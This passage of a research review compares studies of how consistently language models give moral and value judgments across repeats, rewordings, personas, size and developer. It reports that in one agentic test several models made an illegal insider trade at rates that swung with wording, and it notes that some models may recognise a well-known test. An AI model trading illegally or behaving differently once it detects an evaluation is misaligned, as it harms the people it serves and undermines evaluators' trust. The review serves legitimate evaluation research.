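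A Mistral chat model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.48 on the same ipsative measure, about the same as the LLaMA-2 chat model with 70 billion. So other differences between two developers' models can matter more than a tenfold difference in size. But Mistral models of the same size differed widely from one another, so the result should not be credited to the Mistral family as a whole.

The result also depends on whether a family is defined by developer or by series. Grouping Mistral and Mixtral by developer gives a second family in which stability rises with size. The chat version of Mistral, the smaller model, has an ipsative stability of 0.48, and the chat version of Mixtral has 0.84. However, Mixtral's chat version also went through an extra stage of tuning, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size either.

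Compression had a smaller effect. Storing Mixtral's parameters at 4 bits each instead of 16 reduces the memory the model needs without changing the number of parameters. This lowered rank-order stability on the Tolkien characters from 0.43 to 0.30, but ipsative stability only from 0.84 to 0.82. The stability of a compressed copy of a stable model may therefore be a little lower than the published figure.

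### Labels and the order of the answers

The labels on the answer options can change which one a model chooses. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined a Moral Machine study by Takemoto. Each prompt described two possible crashes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the model had to choose the better one. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", models often reversed their preferences. Swapping the two labels also changed their choices notably.

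Oh and Demberg found a related flaw in the dilemmas, which did not spread the victims' characteristics evenly across the two labels. If a model always picks Case 1, and Case 1 happens to spare the younger people in 60% of the dilemmas about age, the model will spare the young 60% of the time and the old 40%, and will appear to have a 20-point preference for youth. When they balanced the cases, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several moral factors and seemed to choose at random.

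The models remained accurate under the same prompt changes when the scenario involved no dilemma, so the fragility concerns hard choices and is not a general failure to read the prompt. Oh and Demberg did not set out to compare sizes within a family, and small changes could shift the preferences of every model they tested. Their result still matters for comparing sizes, because if larger models are less prone to favour one label, their Moral Machine preferences will appear to change with size even if their values do not.

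*Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding size constant by testing four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different family. Parameter count can hardly explain differences between these models. But because the study tested only one model per family, the differences could just as well be specific to those four models as typical of their families.

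Du and colleagues used the Portrait Values Questionnaire and a set of 1,613 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions that express different values. They asked every question ten times in the same words. The table shows the share of questions on which a model changed its answer.

| Model | Values questionnaire | Choice of action in dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
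| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |

GLM4-9B changed its answer on every item of the questionnaire and on none of the dilemmas, which made it the noisiest of the four models on the first and the quietest on the second. Du and colleagues suspect that the number of options is responsible, since the questionnaire offers six and the dilemmas two. Whatever the cause, a ranking of families by repeat noise on one set of questions may not hold on another. Costa and colleagues used only one questionnaire to find that family explains nearly all of the variance in log robustness.

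Mistral-7B gave the same answer all ten times to every item of the questionnaire, yet only about 21% of its answers stayed the same after minor changes to the prompts. Consistency across repeats can therefore reveal little about how a model responds to such changes. Answers to the dilemmas generally changed less, with one large exception. When Du and colleagues swapped the content of the two options, Llama-3-8B kept only 36% of its choices of action. Random choice would have kept about half, but the model tended to pick the second option whatever it contained. Changing the labels from numbers to letters had much less effect, and about 87% of its answers stayed the same.

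### The same story told differently

Most people who ask a model for moral advice describe a situation in their own words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 such descriptions from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven altered versions of each story. Two reviewers checked 100 of these versions and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

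The surface edits remove a sentence, change a trivial detail or add an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. The point-of-view edits retell the story in the third person or in a neutral first person without the forum's slang. Other edits add a sentence meant to persuade, such as a claim that everyone the narrator talked to took their side. A stable judge might reasonably react to these, since they add information.

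Four models judged the stories at a temperature of 0.4 and assigned the blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to give a verdict. A flip is a verdict on an altered story that differs from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested 100 unaltered stories per model with a different prompt, either asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. The first column below shows how often the three identical runs gave different verdicts, and the others show flip rates.

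| Model | Repeats disagree | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Explanation first | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% |

Surface edits change GPT-4.1's verdicts more than repetition does. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such edits do little more than repetition, which may hold for DeepSeek. Their noise figure counts a story if any of the three runs disagrees, whereas a flip compares one new answer with the majority. If a model's answers vary between two verdicts, repetition alone produces a flip rate between one third and two thirds of the noise figure. For GPT-4.1 that is roughly 1% to 3%, well below its 7.3% after surface edits. For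 DeepSeek it is about 4% to 9%, which could account for all of its 8.2%. The four models have similar flip rates after surface edits even though their noise figures differ more than threefold.

The changes in point of view had a larger effect, with an average flip rate of 24.3%. The rate was higher for the third-person versions (27.3%) than for the first-person ones (21.3%). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a third-person retelling can change how deliberate an act seems or how close the reader feels to the narrator, so it is debatable how much of this shift is unwanted. They also say in one place that the instructions were tailored to each format and in another that they were identical. If the instructions were tailored, some of the effect comes from them and not from the story.

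No model was the most stable in every column. GPT-4.1 had the lowest flip rate for point of view but the highest for persuasion, and moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts, compared with 11% of Claude's. Part of that gap may arise because the researchers balanced the sample by GPT-4.1's verdicts, which gave it an unusually large share of cases that are hard for GPT-4.1. The selection cannot explain the whole gap, since GPT-4.1 changed only 21% of its verdicts on the same stories when it had to give an explanation before its verdict.

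The flip rate was highest, at 55% on average, when the researchers removed the instructions and let the models answer freely. That figure is less reliable because another model had to convert each free answer into one of the five verdicts, and two people who attempted the same task agreed on only 66% of the answers. Some of the flips will therefore be classification errors. The models blamed the narrator in 9.2% of free answers, compared with 38.2% when the prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation, which is a clearer difference.

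With one model from each developer, these results cannot separate the effect of family from that of size. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave the same stories to four models that reason at length before answering, again one per developer. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most stable, with an overall flip rate of 17.2%, and QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, was the least stable at 22.9%. Among the four ordinary models, OpenAI's had also been the most stable under changes to the instructions, and Alibaba's the least. With four developers, the same two would take these places by chance one time in twelve, so this is only a small hint that family matters and a reason to test more models from each developer.

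### Uncertain verdicts change most

How often a verdict changes depends on the story as well as the model. When a model had blamed the other party, only 8.9% of the altered versions changed its verdict. The rate was 29.8% when it had blamed the narrator, 50.6% when it had blamed everyone and 54.0% when it had blamed no one.

To test whether a model's uncertainty predicts these changes, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model about 200 of the original stories 15 times and calculated the normalised entropy of its verdicts:

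NE = −(sum over verdicts of p × log p) ÷ log 5

Here p is the share of answers that gave a particular verdict, and 5 is the number of possible verdicts. NE is 0 if all answers agree and 1 if they divide equally among the five verdicts. A model that blames the narrator 12 times and the other party 3 times has an NE of 0.31. The average NE was 0.04 for GPT-4.1, 0.06 for Claude, 0.09 for Qwen and 0.16 for DeepSeek.

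Stories with a higher NE flipped more often in all four models. A rise in NE from 0.05 to 0.4 roughly doubled the predicted flip rate, from 15–25% to 35–55% depending on the model. The correlation between NE and flipping ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower figures are safer because they use uncertainty measured on runs 2 to 15 and flips counted against run 1, which prevents one odd answer from raising both. GPT-4.1's correlation may be low simply because its answers hardly vary, which leaves little uncertainty to correlate with flips.

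This is compatible with the finding by Costa and colleagues that robustness and susceptibility are unrelated across models. They compared whole models, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared stories within each model. A model's answers can be easiest to change on the questions where they vary, even if models with more variable answers are not easier to influence in general. The choice of questions can therefore greatly change how stable a model appears, and a test made up of clear cases will make any family look stable.

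### Agents that must act

Changes in wording can have even larger effects when a model has to act rather than just give an opinion. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, started from a published scenario in which an AI stock-trading system can break the law by using inside information. They changed the names of the system, company, manager, stock and software tools, as well as the formatting and wording, first separately and then in combination. They ran each version 300 times at temperature 0.7 and compared how often the model made the illegal trade.

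Between the most and least law-abiding versions, the rate of illegal trading differed by 88.7 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, 71.3 for Mistral Small 24B, 70.7 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 48.7 for Qwen3 235B. Llama never made the illegal trade under some company names and did so in 88.7% of runs under others. With 300 runs per version, chance alone would separate the highest and lowest of 30 versions by only about 12 points. Changes to wording and sentence structure generally had a much stronger effect than changes to names.

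These figures show no trend with size. From the smallest of the four models to the largest, the spreads are 71.3, 88.7, 48.7 and 70.7 points. But each model comes from a different developer, so differences between developers could hide an effect of size.

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the illegal trade. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B are the only pair from one developer, but because their rates were both zero, comparing them cannot show how variability changes with size. Libert and colleagues note that these models may have a firm disposition against insider trading or may have learned to recognise a well-known test.

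For this reason, they wrote three new scenarios for a second experiment with nine models, most of them newer and each from a different developer. In the first scenario, an agent must decide whether to stop a chemical leak without approval. In the second, it must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer, and in the third, whether to disclose details of a bank's data policy. Each scenario has five levels of seriousness and five wordings per level, and they ran each combination 100 times.

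Their stability score compares the wordings at the same level of seriousness:

S = 1 − √(average over levels of (variance between wordings − variance from repeat noise) ÷ 0.30)

The 0.30 is the largest variance that five rates between 0 and 1 can have, so S runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that at every level an agent acts in 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% of runs under the five wordings. The variance of these rates is 0.125. Repeat noise would contribute 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100, or 0.0025, and the score is 0.36. Subtracting repeat noise keeps it from inflating the shift, which is an advantage of this design.

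Libert and colleagues also report the largest gap between two wordings at any one level. The next table lists these gaps beside the spreads from the insider-trading test for the six developers that appear in both experiments.

| Developer | Insider trading | Spread (points) | New scenarios | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 0 | GPT-5.4 | 97 |
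| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B | 48.7 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 55 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | 70.7 | V4 Pro | 75 |
| Mistral | Small 3.2 24B | 71.3 | Large 2512 | 46 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7 | Llama 3.3 | 73 |

The two orders are closer to opposite than to similar, with a rank correlation of about −0.67. They should be similar if family determined how much wording changes a model's answers. This does not prove that family is irrelevant, because only Meta's row uses the same model in both experiments and the two columns do not measure quite the same thing. It does show that a developer's result on one scenario is a poor guide to its next model's result on another. Mistral's smaller gap in the second experiment is also not evidence that size matters, because the scenario changed along with the model.

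Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest repeat noise in the persona experiment, but the next Sonnet model had the largest gap between wordings in this one. The later model was still stable in some scenarios, and disclosed the bank's data policy in nearly every run at every level of seriousness. The other models' consistency also varied by scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score, which combines stability with three other measures of coherence, was 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the bank.

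Temperature also affected the results. With the original wording of the insider-trading test, DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of zero and in 53.3% at 0.6. An evaluator who tested it only at zero would have concluded that it rarely made the trade.

### Contradictions within one moral theory

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in what models write instead of changes in a rating or choice. They wrote four scenarios and asked about each with questions that stressed duties and rules (deontology), outcomes (utilitarianism) or the character of the person acting (virtue ethics). Each combination of scenario and moral theory had three versions of the question. Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each answered all 36 questions once. The researchers translated the answers, with Gemini's help,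 into statements of formal logic about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and checked each pair of answers within a combination for conflicts.

The paper reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. The highest rate comes from a scenario in which a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband and her child tells her that he is at the shops. Seven of the nine pairs of answers to the questions about duty in that scenario were contradictory. Across all scenarios and theories, the pairs in the paper's tables add up to 19 contradictions out of 108, or 18%.

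Even this figure is hard to interpret as unwanted context shift. One version of the dementia question asks whether it is right to lie to the mother, and another asks about the opposite act, telling her the truth. The standard for a contradiction is also loose. In one example, Llama's first answer was that the morality of the choice depends on motives and consequences, and its second was that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her. Nokhiz and colleagues count these answers as a conflict because they do not mean exactly the same thing, but a person could easily hold both views. Each model also answered each question only once, so some of the conflicts could be random variation that would appear even if the wording stayed the same.

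Mistral-7B had 4 contradictions out of 36 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B had 10 and GPT-OSS-20B had 5. The largest model had only one more than the smallest. Mistral and Llama are close in size, so parameter count probably doesn't explain the gap between them. But the gap is also weak evidence of a difference between their families, because the comparison includes only one small model from each developer and few pairs.

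## Regressions across many models of different sizes

Most of the studies so far tested only a handful of models from each developer, too few to estimate the effect of size precisely. Other studies have tested dozens of models and looked for a trend across them. In the largest of these, size is a better predictor than family, but most of them measure a model's average answer rather than how much its answers vary.

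Two models can have the same average preference but differ greatly in how consistently they answer. Suppose both spare the younger person in 70% of dilemmas about age. One always gives the same verdict on the same dilemma, while the other has a 70% chance of sparing the younger person each time it answers. A regression on average preferences treats them as identical, although the second model has far more repeat noise.

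### Distance from human preferences

Takemoto tested 75 configurations of language models with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. A configuration is one version of a model in one mode, so a model that can answer directly or after reasoning at length may count twice. Most configurations judged 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas, but those that reasoned at length judged only the first 5,000 because they take longer to answer.

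For each of the nine factors in the dilemmas, Takemoto calculates the average marginal component effect. This is the change in the probability that a model spares someone when one factor changes, such as from elderly to young, and everything else stays the same. The distance D between a model and the human average combines all nine effects:

D = √(sum over the nine factors of (model's effect − human effect)²)

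In an invented example with two factors, people have an effect of 0.5 for young over old and 0.6 for humans over pets, and a model has effects of 0.3 and 0.9. The distance between them is √(0.2² + 0.3²), or 0.36. A model that answers at random has effects of zero, so its distance is 0.78. A model can therefore be far from people because it barely responds to the factors, or because it applies one of them more rigidly than people do. Takemoto also points out that the human data mostly reflect Western participants. A short distance means that a model agrees with those participants' average preferences, which doesn't make its morals better.

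Distance falls with the number of parameters S in proportion to S^−0.10. A model with ten times the parameters therefore has about 21% less distance, and halving the distance takes about 1,000 times the parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, which has about 3,700 times as many parameters, the distance falls by 56%.

Size alone explains half of the variance in log distance (R squared 0.50), but this share depends heavily on the width of the size range. The decline is more certain than its exact shape. A logarithmic curve, in which each tenfold increase in size reduces distance by the same amount instead of the same percentage, fits nearly as well (R squared 0.47). The two R squared values are not strictly comparable, because the first is for log distance and the second is for distance.

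### Size against family

Takemoto then fitted a mixed-effects model in which the slope for size can vary by family. It also includes the release date, whether the language model reasons at length, and an interaction that lets the benefit of reasoning depend on size. The table converts the coefficients from powers of ten into percentages. Its first two rows apply to language models that answer directly.

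| Comparison | Change in log D | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | −0.12 | 24% shorter |
| Largest size tested instead of smallest | −0.43 | 63% shorter |
| Reasoning at length, 1 billion parameters | −0.16 | 30% shorter |
| Reasoning at length, 100 billion parameters | −0.04 | 9% shorter |
| One standard deviation between families | 0.019 | about 4% |
| One standard deviation of unexplained variation | 0.091 | about 23% |

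Size clearly matters more than family for this outcome. Size explains about half of the variance, so its contribution has a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, about the same as that of the unexplained variation and about five times the 0.019 for family. Comparing 0.019 with 0.43 would exaggerate the gap, because 0.43 is a full range rather than a standard deviation.

The family estimate is rough, however, because Claude, GPT and Mistral are all in the "Other" group. Any difference between the three counts as unexplained variation rather than a family effect. This grouping would have hidden a lead like the one Claude has in Costa and colleagues' robustness scores.

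The regression also estimates a correlation of exactly −1 between the families' starting levels and their slopes, a common sign that there are too few families to estimate both. Taken literally, this means all five lines cross at about 13 billion parameters. The standard deviation of 0.019 applies at 1 billion parameters and grows to about 0.03 at either end of the range, which is still small compared with the effect of size.

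The sizes of the closed models are estimates from a paper about detecting errors in clinical notes, and they are uncertain too. Random errors in a predictor usually flatten its estimated slope, so they probably didn't create the size effect. But the estimates could have contributed to it if whoever made them assumed that better models must be larger.

Models that reason at length are closer to people, mainly when they are small. At 10 billion parameters, reasoning reduces their distance from people by about 20%, roughly as much as a sevenfold increase in size would. The estimated benefit disappears at around 550 billion parameters. Release date made no detectable difference, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

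The size trend is a much weaker guide for choosing between two particular models. If the unexplained variation follows a bell curve, a model with ten times the parameters of another from the same family is the closer of the two about 82% of the time, but one with twice the parameters is closer only about 61% of the time.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier study of 52 models, found a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance from people among open models, but there were large exceptions. Llama 3 8B was at a distance of about 0.8, while Llama 3.1 8B, an update of the same size, was at about 1.6. Under the later power law, a model would have to be a thousand times smaller to be twice as far away. Claude 3 Opus was also further from people than Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its series, and GPT-4o was further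 away than GPT-4.

### Whether larger models are more alike

Takemoto also claims that variance decreases with size, and concludes that larger models make more reliable and consistent moral judgments. Takemoto bases this claim on visual inspection of a graph in which the larger models lie closer to the trend line. The supplement lists the regression coefficients and plots each family separately, but contains no formal test of whether the variance changes.

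Some narrowing would appear even if large models were no more alike in other respects. Small models that reason at length are about 30% closer to people than small models that don't, while the largest models show no such gap. Raw distances also bunch together as they get shorter, even if the percentage differences between models stay the same. Regressing the squared residuals on size would be a simple test, and Takemoto has published the necessary distances.

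A positive result would mean that large models are at similar distances from the human average. This narrower spread between models would not show that each model behaves more predictably, because the study does not test whether a model gives the same verdict when a dilemma is repeated or reworded.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that capable models become alike. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which one the model preferred. Few of these outcomes are moral dilemmas, but many involve moral or political values.

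From the choices, they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number that represents how much the model values it. They assume that the utility of an outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for instance, the model chooses x with probability Φ(1), or 84%.

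Mazeika and colleagues then compared each model's list of utilities with those of the four models closest to it in ability, measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The standard deviation between neighbouring models fell substantially as MMLU scores rose. These scores depend on training as well as parameter count, so the trend reflects capability more than size alone.

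They suspect that the models converge because developers pre-train them on much of the same text. Part of the convergence could come from noise falling as models improve, which would make their measured utilities look more similar even if the underlying values had not changed. If two weak models had identical underlying utilities but half the variance in each set of estimates were noise, their measured correlation would be only 0.5.

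### Moving away from a human baseline

Kirgis reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the Moral Machine result. The study used 116 short descriptions of someone violating a moral foundation or a social norm, such as an employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The 21 listed models from six developers rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

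For most models, each rating is the average of ten answers, so the study measures the models' average position and the spread between models. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely, with the largest gap on loyalty.

Kirgis reduced the ratings to the two dimensions along which they varied most and plotted the models with the human average. Models from the same developer tended to cluster. The newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lay furthest from the human average. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI lay closer, as did earlier and smaller models from all developers.

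This is weaker evidence about size than Takemoto's regression. The plot doesn't separate size from age and capability, and distances on it reflect only two dimensions. Kirgis did not fit a regression on size and describes the results as preliminary. The clustering by developer is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on separating size from age.

Still, both results could be right, because the instruments measure different things. The Moral Machine presents choices about whom to save, and none of its nine factors concerns loyalty. A larger model that puts more weight on preventing harm and less on loyalty could move towards the human average in crash dilemmas and away from it in judgments of disloyal employees. The baselines also differ, since one is international and the other represents only the United States.

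The range of models may matter even more. Takemoto includes models with fewer than a billion parameters, some of which may hardly respond to the details of a dilemma. As models grow, they could first approach human preferences because they start responding to those details, and later move past those preferences. Kirgis mainly tested large flagship models, where only the later movement would be visible. Claude 3 Opus ranks behind Haiku on the Moral Machine, which fits this explanation, though a single pair is not much evidence. Refitting Takemoto's regression to only the models above, say, 70 billion parameters would be a better test.

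Kirgis reports growing differences between models, which also conflicts with the convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found. The evidence for convergence is stronger, because Mazeika and colleagues directly calculated the spread between models of similar ability. But their average over 500 varied outcomes could easily hide growing disagreement about a narrower subject, such as loyalty.

### Coherent preferences and the format of the question

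Mazeika and colleagues also studied variation within each model, which does seem to fall as capability rises. They asked about each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picks option A, whichever outcome that is, will choose each outcome half the time and appear to have no preference, as will a model that picks at random. More capable models had preferences further from 50%, so they must have had less repeat noise, less sensitivity to order, or both, but the combined figure doesn't show which.

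More capable models had fewer contradictions among their own preferences. A cycle occurs when a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately.

Changing the order of the options alters the context only slightly. A more demanding test replaced the two options with an open question, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. More capable models more often gave the outcome with the highest estimated utility, and the largest did so in over 60% of cases. The difference between formats therefore shrank with capability but remained considerable.

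Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that the preferences a model expresses in one format do little to predict those it expresses in another. They tested five large models, each from a different developer, on questions from international opinion surveys at a temperature of zero. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

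They also had models compare job application letters that expressed different cultural values, such as long-term or short-term thinking. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the preference between long-term and short-term letters by 0.77 on their effect-size index, but the preference about hierarchy by only 0.02. Asking the model to judge as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach changed some preferences greatly and others very little. The size of these context shifts depends on the value as well as on the change to the prompt.

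Khan and colleagues' most direct challenge is to Mazeika and colleagues' report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. With four answer options, each favouring one country, they found unequal preferences, as the original study had. When they added a neutral fifth option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Adding one option changed GPT-4o's answers from a ranking of countries to complete equality, which is a very large context shift in a capable model. Mazeika's group can reply that a model may deny having a preference when asked outright and still act on one when it has to choose. That is a fair defence of forced choice, since some real decisions have no neutral option, but it doesn't show that the measured exchange rate describes the model's values in general.

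The objection does not undermine the trend with capability, because Khan and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes. Capable models could have more consistent preferences than weak ones within one format and still change them when the format changes. The study also cannot show whether family predicts these changes.

### Reasons, choices and size

A model's explanations may also vary with size, even where its choices do not. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and one about stealing food. They used three kinds of prompt and collected three answers for each. Another language model assigned the reasoning in each answer to one of the six stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. The stages run from avoiding punishment, through obeying social rules, to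 applying universal principles.

Across 13 models, the correlation between log parameter count and average stage was 0.52. The averages ranged only from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for Qwen3-235B, and even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, scored 5.17. The researchers report p < 0.05, but the correlation meets that threshold only in a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07.

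Grouping the published averages by developer explains 29% of their variance, less than the 42% that six random groups with the same numbers of models would explain on average. The Qwen models alone cover the entire range of averages. Log parameter count explains 27% of the variance, compared with about 8% for a random predictor. This is modest evidence that size matters, but there is no evidence here that family does.

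Kasat and colleagues also compared three size tiers across 234 individual scores and found that the tiers explained only 5% of the variance. They report a p-value of 0.003, which is too low because the test treats each model's 18 scores as if they came from 18 different models.

*MoReBench*, a Scale Labs benchmark that evaluates the process of moral reasoning as well as its outcome, found that scaling laws did not predict how well models performed. This is compatible with Takemoto's power law, because a model can make the same choices as most people but justify them badly.

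Kasat and colleagues looked for such mismatches by comparing the stage of a model's reasons with the stage they associated with its choice. The mid-sized models GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest mismatches. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, which are larger and had extra training in reasoning, had the smallest, though some remained. Their size, this training or both could explain the difference. The measure is also debatable because it treats breaking a rule as the more principled choice. It might count keeping a promise out of respect for a universal principle as a mismatch.

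They also measured how consistent each model's stage was across the six dilemmas, which is a form of context shift. Larger models tended to be less consistent, but the correlation (−0.46) was not statistically significant. The paper is unclear about how large these differences are. Its main text reports that every model scored above 0.90 on the consistency index, while a graph caption describes DeepSeek V3.1 as notably low. Ministral 8B was almost perfectly consistent, which is not necessarily a strength. People reason at different stages about different problems, and a model that always reasons at the same stage may be repeating a style of answer regardless of the dilemma.

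## The same base model trained in different ways

A regression across dozens of models compares models that differ in many ways at once. Comparing models that have the same size and pre-training but different later training is a more direct way to find out what a family effect consists of. These comparisons show that later training can increase repeat noise several-fold. It can also change context shift, which Costa and colleagues attribute to pre-training.

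### From family to training stage

Costa and colleagues use differences between models to infer which stage of training mainly determines robustness and which mainly determines susceptibility. Because family explains nearly all of the variation in repeat noise and size has no clear effect, they conclude that robustness mainly reflects choices developers make in post-training. Susceptibility varies little and shows no clear pattern by family, so they conclude that it mainly comes from pre-training, where developers use similar text and the same objective of predicting the next token.

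The first conclusion doesn't follow from the family effect alone, because a developer's models may share pre-training data as well as post-training. Suppose developer A's model has a repeat noise of 0.05 points and developer B's has 0.30.

| | A's post-training | B's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| A's base model | 0.05 | unknown |
| B's base model | unknown | 0.30 |

Post-training would explain the gap if A's base model with B's post-training had a noise of about 0.30, and pre-training would explain it if the noise were about 0.05. All 15 models in the study combine a developer's own base model with its own post-training, so family would explain the same share of the variance whichever stage caused the gap. The lack of a size effect doesn't show which stage it was either, since the large and small models in a family can share both.

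The second conclusion has a similar problem. Susceptibility could vary little because developers' post-training is similar. Most of them use supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate sample answers, and preference optimisation, where it learns to favour answers that people or other models rated more highly. The questionnaire could also explain the small variation. All 15 models played the same 100 characters, and any model that reads "traditionalist" correctly will change its answers about authority, whichever stage of training taught it to do so.

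The persona selection model, an account published by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic in 2026, offers a better argument for the second conclusion. On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, later training should change how the assistant behaves but leave the other characters mostly unchanged. Researchers can test this prediction by training a model further and measuring its susceptibility again.

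### Tuned models and their bases

In 2024, Kovač and colleagues compared seven tuned versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Mixtral models, not counting a compressed copy, with their base models. When the models answered the values questionnaire without playing a character, every tuned version ranked its values more consistently across conversation topics than its base model did. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the correlation was 0.17 before tuning and 0.47 after.

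The benefit was less clear when the models played characters and were measured on how well they kept those characters' differences. This may be because tuning mainly trains a model to be one consistent assistant, which gives it little practice at keeping Gandalf distinct from Boromir. That explanation would fit the persona selection model.

These results measure context shift. They cannot show whether tuning also reduces repeat noise, which is the quantity that differs so much between families.

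Two models of the same size that were tuned differently also gave different results, but neither was more stable in general. Without a character, Zephyr had an ipsative stability of 0.62, compared with 0.48 for version 0.2 of Mistral's own chat model. With Tolkien characters, Mistral's chat model was more stable, with the third-highest rank-order stability of all 21 models, while Zephyr was not among the top six.

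The two versions of GPT-3.5, released a few months apart, are less informative because their scores were close and outsiders cannot check what OpenAI changed between them.

### Three assistants on one Mistral base

Sauter and Schirmer provide a cleaner comparison, because three of their 22 models share a named base, Mistral-7B-v0.1. Mistral built its own chat model by supervised fine-tuning on undisclosed data. The developer of OpenHermes also used supervised fine-tuning, on more than a million synthetic and public examples. Hugging Face trained Zephyr with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation.

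The study measured how much adding a relevant detail to a moral dilemma shifts the models' choices. Its flip rate is the share of dilemmas in which the added detail changes which action the model usually prefers. Its boundary mass is the share in which the model's original preference is within 10 percentage points of an even split. Both use preferences averaged over 60 answers, with ten repeats for each combination of three question forms and two option orders.

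Across all 22 models, those with more near-even preferences tend to flip more often, since a small push is enough to reverse such a preference. OpenHermes and Zephyr, however, flip more often than Mistral's chat model despite having fewer near-even preferences. Size and pre-training cannot explain the extra flips either, because all three models share them, so the difference must come from the later training.

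Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether the details that shift people's judgments most have the largest effect on the models' judgments. They compared the models with 132 survey participants on 20 dilemmas. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the dilemmas by how much judgments shifted gives the same order for the model as for people.

| Model | Later training | Stated consequences | Emotional detail | Close relationship |
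|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.17 | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| OpenHermes | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Zephyr | Supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation | 0.54 | 0.22 | −0.05 |

On the original dilemmas, all three models agreed with the human majority in 35% to 40% of cases. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that later training can meaningfully shape a model's sensitivity to context. The correlations alone are weak evidence for this because, with only 20 dilemmas, the difference between two of them has a standard error of roughly 0.35. The largest gap in the table, between OpenHermes and Mistral's chat model on emotional details, is about 0.6, less than two standard errors. The flip rates are better evidence because they are based on many more dilemmas.

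The comparison also can't show which part of the later training matters. OpenHermes and Zephyr differ both in their training data and in whether they went through preference optimisation, and the data behind Mistral's chat model are secret.

Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that pre-training determines context shift in general. It is weaker evidence about susceptibility to personas, because telling a model that the hostages are its family is a different kind of change from telling it to be a factory worker.

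### Further training on code

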